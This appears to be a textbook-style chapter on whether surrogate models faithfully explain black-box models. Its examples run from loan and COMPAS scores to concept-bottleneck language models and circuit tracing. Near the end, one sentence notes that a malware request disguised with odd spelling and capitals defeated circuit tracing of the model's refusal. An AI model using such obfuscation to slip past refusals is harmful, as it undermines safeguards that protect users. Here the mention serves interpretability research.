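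Whether to fix complexity, coverage or fidelity depends on the user. If a loan officer can take in at most five features, that limit fixes the complexity, and the developer then looks for an acceptable balance of coverage and fidelity. A regulator might demand 95% fidelity and accept whatever complexity and coverage result. If the users are all applicants for one kind of loan, the coverage is fixed.

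Poyiadzi and colleagues also show that the content of an explanation can depend on the radius. They trained a neural network on a toy data set of two interlocking crescents, drew 2,000 points from circles of different sizes around one case, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs in each circle. The first feature's weight was positive in the largest circle and negative in the smaller ones, where fidelity was higher. Someone who used only one radius would not have seen that the sign could change.

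They therefore advise developers to fit surrogates over a range of radii. In another test, they fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh sample of 200 points, to see how much the weights varied by chance. A weight that keeps its sign across many radii and samples is safer to report than one that has that sign at only one setting. These examples had only two features, and the advice is harder to follow with real data that has many. Filling a neighbourhood then takes far more points, and a circle treats a change in age like a change in income unless the developer decides how to scale them.

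*Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers publish certain details with a local surrogate, including how they defined the neighbourhood and drew the samples, the $R^2$ inside the neighbourhood, and how much the result changes with the random seed. The paper uses "coverage" in a different sense, to mean the share of test cases where a local fit is acceptable, and recommends that developers mark the regions where the global surrogate is unreliable. For the second row of the table, an adequate statement would be that $3x_1+2x_2-6$ explains 91% of the variation in *f* when $x_1$ is between 0 and 4 and $x_2$ between 1 and 5, with all values in that range equally likely.

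## Testing whether the simple model is faithful

That 91% is a score on only one measure of fidelity, and a surrogate can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a complex model *f* predicts the default risks below for five applicants, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Same decision as *f* | $R^2$ | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
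| Complex model *f* | 10% | 18% | 22% | 30% | 90% | | | |
| Surrogate A | 12% | 21% | 19% | 31% | 88% | 3 of 5 | 0.99 | 2 points |
| Surrogate B | 2% | 5% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 5 of 5 | 0.44 | 22 points |

The agreement rate measures fidelity on decisions. Surrogate A follows the scores closely but reverses the decision for the two applicants nearest the cut-off. Surrogate B reproduces every decision but gets most of the risks badly wrong. Agreement matters more for explaining refusals, but a lender that also sets interest rates by the score needs a surrogate with small errors.

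The last column is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the surrogate's predictions and those of *f*. It is often more useful than $R^2$ for a local surrogate, because $R^2$ compares the error with how much *f* varies. If *f* gives half the applicants in a neighbourhood 10% and the other half 12%, a surrogate that is always wrong by one percentage point has an $R^2$ of 0, even though the error would hardly matter.

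Like $R^2$ in the product example, this error depends heavily on the size of the neighbourhood. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, drew 50,000 fresh points around each case and compared the surrogate's probabilities with the black box's. On a data set of wines, LIME's local line for a neural network had an RMSE of 0.064 at a width of 0.1 and 0.499 at LIME's default width (about 2.7 for these 13 features). A surrogate that predicted 50% for every wine would have an error of at most 0.5. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the default width isn't truly local. Their own method draws points only from inside the neighbourhood and fits lines that can bend. Its errors at the same two widths were 0.008 and 0.202.

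### Changing an input

All these measures compare the two models on the same inputs. A stricter test changes one input and compares how much each model's output changes. For the lender whose applicants nearly all have equal scaled debt and repayments, $R^2$ is close to 1 if *f* uses only debt and the surrogate uses only repayments. But if the tester raises an applicant's debt by one unit and keeps her repayments the same, the output of *f* rises by one and the surrogate's doesn't change. The test's weakness is that it creates an applicant unlike any in the data, and *f* may give odd outputs for her.

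In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of comparison on eleven language models to test whether researchers can explain a company's closed model by studying one whose workings they can inspect. The models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each pair of models, the team calculated $r^2$, the squared correlation, between the models' confidence in the answers. They then removed one sentence at a time and correlated the changes in confidence.

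The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the answers and 0.451 for the changes, so models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. Nobody had fitted these models to each other, and a surrogate trained on its target might do better. Part of the match in answers is also inflated. For one pair, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o, $r^2$ for the answers was 0.66 over all questions but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was yes and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was no. Much of the apparent match was agreement about which answer was right. Among questions that both models answered correctly, $r^2$ could be higher for the changes than for the answers.

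An explanation that only lists important features produces no output to compare with the model's. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Yang, Du and Hu, 2019) describes the usual substitute, which is to remove or mask the listed features and see how much the prediction changes. A large change supports the explanation but doesn't show that the list is complete, because a feature left off might have changed the prediction just as much.

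*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) tests explanations by comparing cases. Consistency is the probability that two people who receive the same explanation also receive the same decision. Sufficiency is the probability that someone to whom an explanation applies gets the decision it was used to explain, even if the system gave that person a different explanation. Suppose a lender tells 200 refused applicants that their debt exceeds 40% of their income, and gives nobody else that explanation. Its consistency is 100%. But if 500 applicants have debts that high and the lender approved 300 of them, its sufficiency is only 40%, and a refused applicant could fairly ask why those 300 got loans.

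For a surrogate tree, where each leaf is an explanation, the two measures are equal and are stricter than the agreement rate. In a leaf where *f* refuses 90% of applicants, a surrogate that predicts refusal agrees with *f* 90% of the time, but two applicants picked at random from that leaf get the same decision 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

SHAP is perfectly consistent because its amounts add up to the prediction, so applicants with identical explanations always get the same prediction. That guarantee is weak if every applicant gets a slightly different set of amounts, because no two explanations are then identical. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that an outsider can't verify the faithfulness of a system whose explanations never cover more than one case.

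### What an average hides

A surrogate may agree with *f* on 94% of 10,000 applicants and still be nearly useless for some of them:

| | Applicants | Agreement | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 800 | 60% | 320 |
| Everyone else | 9,200 | 97% | 276 |
| All | 10,000 | 94% | 596 |

The group makes up 8% of the applicants and has more than half of the disagreements.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for such gaps in four data sets on income, law students, intensive-care patients and defendants. On each they trained a logistic regression and a neural network as black boxes, then approximated both with LIME, SHAP, an additive model and a small tree. The largest gap was in LIME's approximation of the neural network that predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, where agreement for one racial group was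 21 percentage points below the average. For the same network, the gap was up to 13.5 points with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. On the patients and defendants, most gaps were two points or less.

The group with the worst explanations was sometimes the majority. In the income data, LIME's agreement with the neural network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower agreement was 6.9 points below the average, which implies that it made up about two-thirds of the people. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, but gaps appeared once the researchers limited it to a few, as developers often do to keep explanations short. Giving more weight during training to the groups or cases the surrogates got wrong narrowed some gaps but closed few.

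Uneven fidelity can also mislead an auditor who uses a surrogate to judge whether *f* is fair. Suppose *f* approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while the surrogate approves 66% and 60%. The auditor would see a gap of 6 percentage points, but the real gap is 20. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the two gaps differ by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors for the two groups. Here the errors are −4 points for men and +10 for women, a difference of 14. A company can also choose a surrogate that makes its model look better than it is.

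Lopsided decisions also inflate agreement. If *f* approves 90% of cases, a surrogate that always approves agrees with it on 90% of them but explains nothing. Coding approval as 1 and refusal as 0 gives this surrogate an $R^2$ of −0.11, worse than predicting the average. Reporting agreement separately for approvals and refusals reveals the problem, since agreement is 100% for approvals and 0% for refusals. Balagopalan and colleagues encountered this problem when they restricted the law-school models to features that carried no information about race. Every black box and surrogate then gave all students the same prediction, so the fidelity gaps fell to zero but the explanations were trivial.

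A developer should therefore choose the groups and set the minimum agreement for each before fitting a surrogate, and collect enough test cases in every group. If the surrogate matches the model on 47 of 50 cases, the estimated agreement is 94%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 84% to 98%. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also recommends comparing the stability of explanations between groups.

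### Would a perfect surrogate make the model unnecessary?

Rudin argues against using surrogates. If a surrogate matched the original model completely, it could make the decisions and nobody would need the original. If it doesn't match completely, some explanations are wrong. With 90% agreement, a tenth are wrong, and a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is correct. Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

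The first half of the dilemma holds only if the perfect surrogate is also short enough to read. The exact tree for the breast cancer forest had hundreds of leaves, too many to read.

An approximation can be good enough for a stated purpose if its error is known. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example of a program that recognises animals. An explanation of the program that ignores marsupials may be reasonable in North America but is not in Australia. Similarly, an auditor who wants to know whether missed payments generally count for more than income can use a surrogate that is wrong about a few unusual applicants. But the error measured on one population is weak evidence of the error on another, so a lender that expands into a new region has to measure fidelity again.

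The lender has both models, so it can run them on every application and withhold the surrogate's explanation whenever their outputs disagree. Rudin's claim that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong is therefore too strong when applied to outputs. With 94% agreement, withholding these explanations would leave about 600 of 10,000 applicants without one, and as the table above shows, they might mostly belong to one group.

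Running both models doesn't help when the surrogate reaches the same output in a different way. Rudin considers this the more important problem, and proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That concedes part of the reply, because a summary can be useful for statements about applicants in general, such as that refusals rise steeply after the second missed payment. But the reply fails when a person asks why the lender refused her. She wants to know what *f* did with her application, and she can't learn that from a known error rate over other people.

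A lender usually keeps a black box because it predicts better than any constrained model the lender could train. Using a surrogate to explain that advantage is common but especially risky. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that linear surrogates often matched a neural network's outputs closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than the network, and sometimes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data. Even if a surrogate explains 95% of the variation in a network's outputs, the network's advantage may lie in the remaining 5%.

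### ProPublica's model of COMPAS

The best-known dispute about what a fitted model can reveal concerns COMPAS, the commercial score that predicts re-arrest. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores of defendants in Florida. It used a regression to separate the effect of race from those of criminal history, later re-offending, age and gender. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to be predicted to commit a future crime of any kind, and 77% more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing a violent one. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis.

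Rudin objects that ProPublica fitted a linear model containing race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may be linked to race only through age and criminal history.

A linear model can go wrong here, for example with a made-up score that depends only on age. In the data, everyone in group A is either 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30.

| | Age 20, group A | Age 30, group B | Age 40, group A |
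|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 13 − 0.3 × age, plus 1 for group A | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The score drops quickly between ages 20 and 30 and slowly afterwards. A straight line can't follow that bend, so the linear surrogate makes up the difference by adding a point for belonging to group A. It then matches the score for every person in the data, so its agreement rate and its $R^2$ are both perfect, but a reader would wrongly conclude that belonging to group A raises the score. A tester can reveal the mistake by changing a 30-year-old's group from B to A, which raises the surrogate's output to 5 but leaves the true score at 4.

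Nobody outside Northpointe could run that test on COMPAS without its formula. If the company had published the formula, there would have been little to argue about on this point.

ProPublica has a fair defence. Its article states of the COMPAS questionnaire that "Race is not one of the questions", so it did not claim that the formula contains race. The regression also controlled for whether people later re-offended, which no score could have used as an input. This suggests ProPublica wanted to measure a disparity between similar people, not reconstruct the formula. Its other main finding required no regression. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) reports that the predictions were right about equally often for white and black defendants (59% and 63%), but that black defendants were often rated a higher risk than they turned out to be, while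 white defendants were more often wrongly rated low-risk.

The difference in errors is calculated from the scores and what happened afterwards, so it holds whatever the formula contains. The 45% and 77% are less secure because they depend on the regression having the right shape. In the made-up example, the one-point difference between groups "at the same age" comes entirely from fitting a straight line. Neither the difference in errors nor the two percentages could show which features COMPAS uses.

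### Explanations that change, and explanations that disagree

LIME samples at random, so running it twice on the same decision can produce different weights. If two runs give a loan officer different main reasons for the same refusal, at least one of those reasons is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured stability on eight data sets by repeating each explanation with new random samples. They calculated the cosine similarity of the resulting weights, which is 1 when the weights keep the same proportions. Standard LIME, which uses a linear surrogate, scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on every data set. But its $R^2$ against the black box, a neural network with four hidden layers, ranged from 0.24 to 0.89. Their results for California house prices show that stability is weak evidence of fidelity.

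| Local surrogate | Stability | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with no random sampling (DLIME) | 1.000 | 0.26 |
| Linear (standard LIME) | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| Decision tree | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| Neural decision tree | 0.973 | 0.96 |

DLIME fits its line to real cases near the one it explains, so it produces the same explanation every time, but that explanation describes the network badly. Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure. If two features get weights of 10 and 1 in one run and 10 and −1 in the next, the similarity is 0.98, even though an applicant would not call the explanation stable if the second feature helped her in one run and hurt her in the other.

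Explanations can also change between cases that are almost alike. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared each case's weights with those of its two nearest neighbours, and for standard LIME the average similarity ranged from 0.65 on handwritten digits to 0.98 on house prices in Ames, Iowa. If *f* treats two neighbours differently, a faithful explanation has to change too, so low similarity is not always a fault.

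Two methods that disagree may both be right, as LIME and SHAP were in the product example. Agreement between explanations does not prove much either. Chlenski and colleagues studied attention, the internal weights that govern how much a language model draws on each part of a text. People often read these weights as a sign of importance. Attention patterns were very similar across the open models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90, but they predicted less than 1% of the variation in what happened when the researchers removed sentences. When two explanations conflict, it is useful to state how each one predicts the output of *f* will respond to a particular change in the input, then make that change and see which prediction comes true.

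Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also trained networks with more and more hidden layers on the same data and fitted local surrogates to each. For networks with three or more hidden layers, the $R^2$ of linear LIME often fell below 0.2. Ordinary decision trees also lost fidelity, but neural decision trees, which replace each sharp split with a gradual one, kept most of theirs. They conclude that linear models are "fundamentally incapable" of approximating deep networks.

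Its own results don't support such a general claim. The network in the main experiment had four hidden layers, and linear LIME still reached 0.89 on diabetes and 0.87 on the Ames houses. GLIME, which keeps the linear surrogate but changes the sampling, beat the neural decision tree on two of the eight data sets (0.91 against 0.71 on the Ames houses). The width of the neighbourhood also affects faithfulness. The evidence supports the narrower warning that a developer who replaces a small network with a deeper one can't assume LIME's explanations are as faithful as before, and has to measure their faithfulness again. The suggested remedy makes the surrogate harder to read, because a gradual split sends every applicant partly down both branches, so no single path explains her result.

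### An audit with planted flaws

Nobody knows for certain what a complex model has learned from real data, so a tester can't judge whether an explanation of it is correct. The tester can instead plant a known flaw in the model and see whether the explanation reveals it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) did this on a larger scale.

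They used the records of the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. From 25 facts recorded at the start, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, they trained models to predict death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome they built a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network. They then made three copies of each of these eight models and planted one flaw in each copy:

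- a risk that was too low for a small group, such as women with a particular loss of vision;
- a known risk factor with its effect reversed, so that, for example, drowsy patients appeared safer; or
- a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary value of age, blood pressure or hours since the stroke.

The first and third kinds shifted the model's log-odds by one unit, enough to lower a 20% risk to 8%. Including the eight clean originals, there were 32 models.

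The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI. It had no access to the models' internals, so it wrote short programs that sent data for invented patients to a model and returned the predictions. In a single reply, it had to supply a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected medical relationships. It audited each model three times, in separate sessions with no mention of planted flaws, and took a median of 16 minutes. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the replies before the first session, and a program applied them.

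The surrogates were very close to the models, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 on the log-odds of later patients, against 0.959 for an additive surrogate that an analyst had fitted. The typical difference from the model was 0.126 in log-odds, enough to turn a 20% risk into about 22%. $R^2$ was lowest for the neural networks, at 0.941.

These averages could still conceal a planted flaw. Suppose a surrogate reproduces a model perfectly except that it misses an error of one unit in the log-odds for 6% of patients. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 1.5, the surrogate's $R^2$ is still 0.96, so $R^2$ can't replace the search for flaws.

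The language model reported the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 sessions on flawed models, and listed it first in 68 of those 69. All three misses came from one flawed model, in which the reversed risk factor had the smallest effect of any that Liu and Yang reversed. Because the language model either found a flaw in all three sessions or missed it in all three, the result is better counted as 23 flaws out of 24, which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate.

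A program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24. The comparison favours the program, because Liu and Yang knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. But the language model's instructions also named the three kinds. The study doesn't show how well either would detect a kind of flaw that nobody had described in advance.

The language model reported 1,089 problems that the program could check. Of these, 60% failed the check, when Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failures described something real but small, or true only of some patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described behaviour that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. They sorted the failures this way after seeing the results, so the 15% is less firmly established than the 60%.

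Sessions on clean models produced an average of 17 reported problems, compared with 10 for flawed models, and 21 of the 24 sessions on clean models produced at least one. A hospital therefore can't treat a report alone as a sign that something is wrong. In 11 of those 21 sessions, even the first problem listed did not exist. But each report is a definite claim about the model's predictions, so a program can check it with a few queries before anyone spends time on it.

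The surrogates had a median of 128 terms, while the analyst's had 42. The additional 86 terms reduced unexplained variation from 4.1% to 2.4%. Liu and Yang describe the result as something people can test rather than an account a doctor can read at a glance.

A typical surrogate is somewhat easier to read than its 128 terms suggest. About 100 of them involve a single input, and all the terms for one input add up to one line or curve. The surrogate could therefore be redrawn as at most 25 curves and about 25 terms for pairs of inputs, which is the form of an EBM. An analyst could examine it term by term in an afternoon, but it would still be too much for a doctor at a bedside. It is also longer than some of the models it approximates, since the audited EBMs contained at most ten pairs.

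An explanation with 128 terms can work for an analyst, but not for a doctor or patient. A hospital willing to read that much would do better to use the EBM itself and read the curves that produce its predictions. The clean EBMs had an AUC of 0.794 for both outcomes, compared with 0.792 for the boosted trees and 0.791 and 0.789 for the neural networks.

Liu and Yang also tested whether a faithful description of a model reveals anything about patients. The language model's descriptions of the clean models included 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. After Liu and Yang discarded those that failed a check on the training data, 33% of the rest held, about the same as for candidates from an ordinary statistical scan. Much of what a flexible model learns beyond the well-known risk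 factors is noise, which a faithful surrogate also reproduces.

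## Both routes in language models

The columns in a table of loan records have meanings before training starts, but a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model converts each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which change these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the list at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts that total into a score for every token that could come next.

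Many of the units inside the MLPs, called neurons, respond to a mixture of unrelated things, which makes them unsuitable as features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across several. For example, three concepts can share two neurons if A sets them to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). When only one concept is present, a later layer can identify it from the pair of values. But the first neuron has the same value for B and C, and the second responds to both B and C but not to A, so neither neuron corresponds to a single concept.

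A developer therefore has to create readable features. They can constrain a language model so that it learns them during its own training, or train a separate network whose readable parts imitate a finished model.

### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks past them

A concept bottleneck is a layer whose units stand for named concepts. One part of the network turns the input into concept scores, and a second part predicts the outcome from those scores alone. Each training example needs a label for every concept as well as the outcome, and training minimises two losses, one for wrong concepts and one for wrong predictions. If the second part is a weighted sum, the result resembles a point score whose features are concepts.

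A lender could use such a model to read letters from borrowers who have fallen behind. Its concepts might include "lost a job", "illness" and "disputes the amount". If "lost a job" has a score of 0.8 and a weight of 4, it adds 3.2 to the log-odds of default, and a loan officer can see that contribution.

The officer can still be misled, because a concept's score may reflect information other than the concept it is named for. Suppose two borrowers both report losing a job, and the model gives the first letter 0.8 and the second 0.9 because the second is in imperfect English. The higher score raises the second borrower's log-odds of default by 0.4, making the odds about 1.5 times as high. The officer would take that score as stronger evidence of a lost job. Researchers call this leakage, although it differs from the leakage in the heart-attack study, where a feature revealed the answer. Training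 both parts of the network together encourages this kind of leakage, since any extra information that improves the prediction lowers the total loss.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between the two letters. It would also discard real differences, such as the one between a borrower who has lost a job and one who fears losing it. Rounding would only reduce the leak, because ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible patterns, and some patterns may be more common in letters from one group of people.

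A strict bottleneck also loses whatever its concepts fail to cover. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that relax the bottleneck. Some represent each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which captures more nuance but presumably leaves more room for leakage. Others add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that the second part can also use. A language model called CB-LLM has such a channel and uses adversarial training to strip it of information about the named concepts. An opponent network is trained to recover the concepts from the channel, and the main network is trained to prevent this. The prediction then has to rely on the named units for information about those concepts, though the channel can still carry unnamed information, as it is meant to.

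### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), is the largest test of this design among the models discussed here. All the figures below come from its developers' paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

No existing list of concepts covered the texts a language model learns from, so the team built one automatically. Its pipeline extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. These range from broad topics such as politics to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and include styles such as sarcasm. A trained annotator then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. Any systematic mistakes the annotator made are now part of what the concepts mean inside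 the model.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its bottleneck sits between the last layer of the transformer and the step that scores the possible tokens. For each token $y$, the score divides exactly into

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a remainder that belongs to no named concept. If the score for "olive" is 6.0, Mediterranean cuisine might contribute 3.5, formal tone 0.2 and the remainder 2.3. Because the terms simply add up, suppressing the cuisine concept at that layer lowers the score by exactly 3.5. A user can therefore correct an output by turning a concept up or down, without retraining the model.

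The exact sum explains only the final step, not how the many earlier layers detected that a passage was about Mediterranean food. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the entire model is understandable. They also distinguish two ways in which a concept can be faithful. The numbers may correctly predict the effect of editing the "sports" concept even though the label is incomplete because the same unit also encodes gender, which is a form of leakage that exact arithmetic can't detect.

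The explanation covers less of a prediction when more of it goes through the remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models send more of the prediction through concepts. That trend doesn't show how large the concepts' share is, since a rise from 50% to 60% would fit it as well as one from 90% to 95%. The share is also easy to mismeasure. A remainder that adds 2.3 to every token's score changes nothing, because only differences between scores affect a language model's choice. But a remainder that adds 2.3 to "olive" and nothing to "butter" may decide the output. A more informative test, which an outside tester could run if able to edit the model's internal values, is to delete the remainder and count how often the chosen token changes.

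The developers' main claim is that the concept module adds a small overhead that does not grow with scale. They trained diffusion and next-token models with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module makes up 4% of the parameters at this size, and they expect less than 1% in the largest models.

They describe the cost as a fixed shift in scaling exponents, which govern how the best model size and amount of data grow with computing power. The effect of a fixed shift can still grow with scale. For example, a shift of 0.02 changes the result by 15% over a thousandfold increase in computing power and by 32% over a millionfold one. Supporting the claim that the cost stays constant therefore requires comparing prediction losses with and without the module at each scale.

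On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. A bottlenecked model can therefore be useful. But this comparison can't establish how much the bottleneck lowers performance, because the models also differ in training data, design and amount of training. The paired scaling runs are better evidence of that effect, though they would be more convincing if another laboratory repeated them.

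### A model with almost no connections

The concept module leaves the rest of the transformer unreadable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, an OpenAI study, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead constrain every layer, without naming any concepts in advance. They make nearly all the weights zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages spreading a concept across many neurons.

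Training starts with a dense model, in which nearly every weight is non-zero. After each update, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training proceeds. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A milder limit on the internal signals allows about a quarter of them to be non-zero at a time.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test how readable the models were. Each task was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, the fewest parts of the model that could still do the task. A pruning algorithm switched parts off by freezing them at their average value, and continued as long as the loss on the task stayed at or below a target. The usual target, 0.15, corresponds to a probability of about 86%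 for the correct continuation.

The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Freezing everything outside a circuit left performance on the task intact, while removing only the circuit badly damaged it. By this test, the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task, though Gao and colleagues consider it an imperfect test of faithfulness.

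One of the circuits closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model does this in two stages.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (a unit that copies information between positions) uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second neuron's signal as the content to copy. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

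Attention finds the quotation mark by giving each earlier token a weight proportional to $e^{qk}$, where $q$ comes from the current token and $k$ from the earlier one. If $q$ is 1, and $k$ is 5 at the quotation mark and 0 at nine other tokens, the mark receives 94% of the weight. In the real circuit, $q$ is a positive constant, so the head favors quotation marks whatever the current token is.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections serve other purposes or none. The researchers hope that 41 is few enough for someone to find such a circuit by following the connections, without knowing the task beforehand.

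A second circuit gave a stronger test because it led to predictions about untested cases. The task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding tokens and compares the average with a threshold. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 of a flat list with one bracket among 10. The model did close long nested lists wrongly, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also led the sparse model to the wrong answer, as the circuit implied.

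These successes come from an easy sample. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, then worked out each by hand in about a day. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. Making a sparse model larger improves the balance between ability and readability, but keeping it readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains difficult. Gao and colleagues judge that such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". A company that needs a competitive language model can't get one this way. Steerling-8B's constraint requires less computing power but provides a far shallower explanation.

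### Replacing part of a finished model

Most developers start from an existing dense model. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic approximate such a model with a replacement model, a copy that keeps the original attention but replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, whose parts are more readable.

1. The researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record what goes into and comes out of each MLP.
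2. At each layer $\ell$, the transcoder has a large number of features that read the residual stream $x^\ell$. Each feature stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. Their activations are $a^\ell=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$.
3. An active feature can contribute to the imitation of the MLP in its own layer and in every later one, so the imitated output of layer $\ell$ is a sum over all the layers up to it:

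$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

4. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_\ell\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\big)$$

The first term is the imitation error. The second penalizes every active feature, and the developer sets the penalty's strength with $\lambda$ and $c$. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

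The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token. Its normalised imitation error was 21.7%. A transcoder for a small research model with 18 layers had 10 million features, of which 88 were active at a time, and its error was 11.5%.

With this transcoder in place of the MLPs, the small model's most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues counted only tokens that the original model predicted correctly and with less than 80% confidence. Tokens it predicted more confidently would probably be easier to match, so the rate over ordinary text may be higher. Even so, the replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. Errors in early layers feed into later ones and accumulate.

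A closer match would not by itself make the circuits informative. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced features in small and medium-sized models that store and retrieve facts about a user. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, they report that the replacement model's top token matched the original's in 98.7% of cases. But switching off the ten main features of its circuits for extracting and recalling facts had no more effect than switching off randomly chosen features. Doing the same to the circuit for deciding whether to update a stored fact had a clear effect.

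### Tracing one answer

To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for its prompt alone. They copy the attention patterns from the original run and, at every layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation. The model's output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence of fidelity because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

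With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph and remove the less important parts. They can usually remove nine-tenths of the nodes and still have a graph that explains only about 20% less of the behaviour, but the remaining graph may have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that make the word's first letter more likely in the output, and these activate others that make "DAG" more likely.

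The error terms show how much such a graph leaves out, since the graph does not explain where they come from. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that leads back to the prompt instead of to error terms. For one prompt, it was 0.61. Transcoders whose features each write to only one layer scored 0.37. When a request to write malware was disguised with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the graph could not explain why the model refused.

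Because attention is held fixed, the graph also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model produces "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which attention finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

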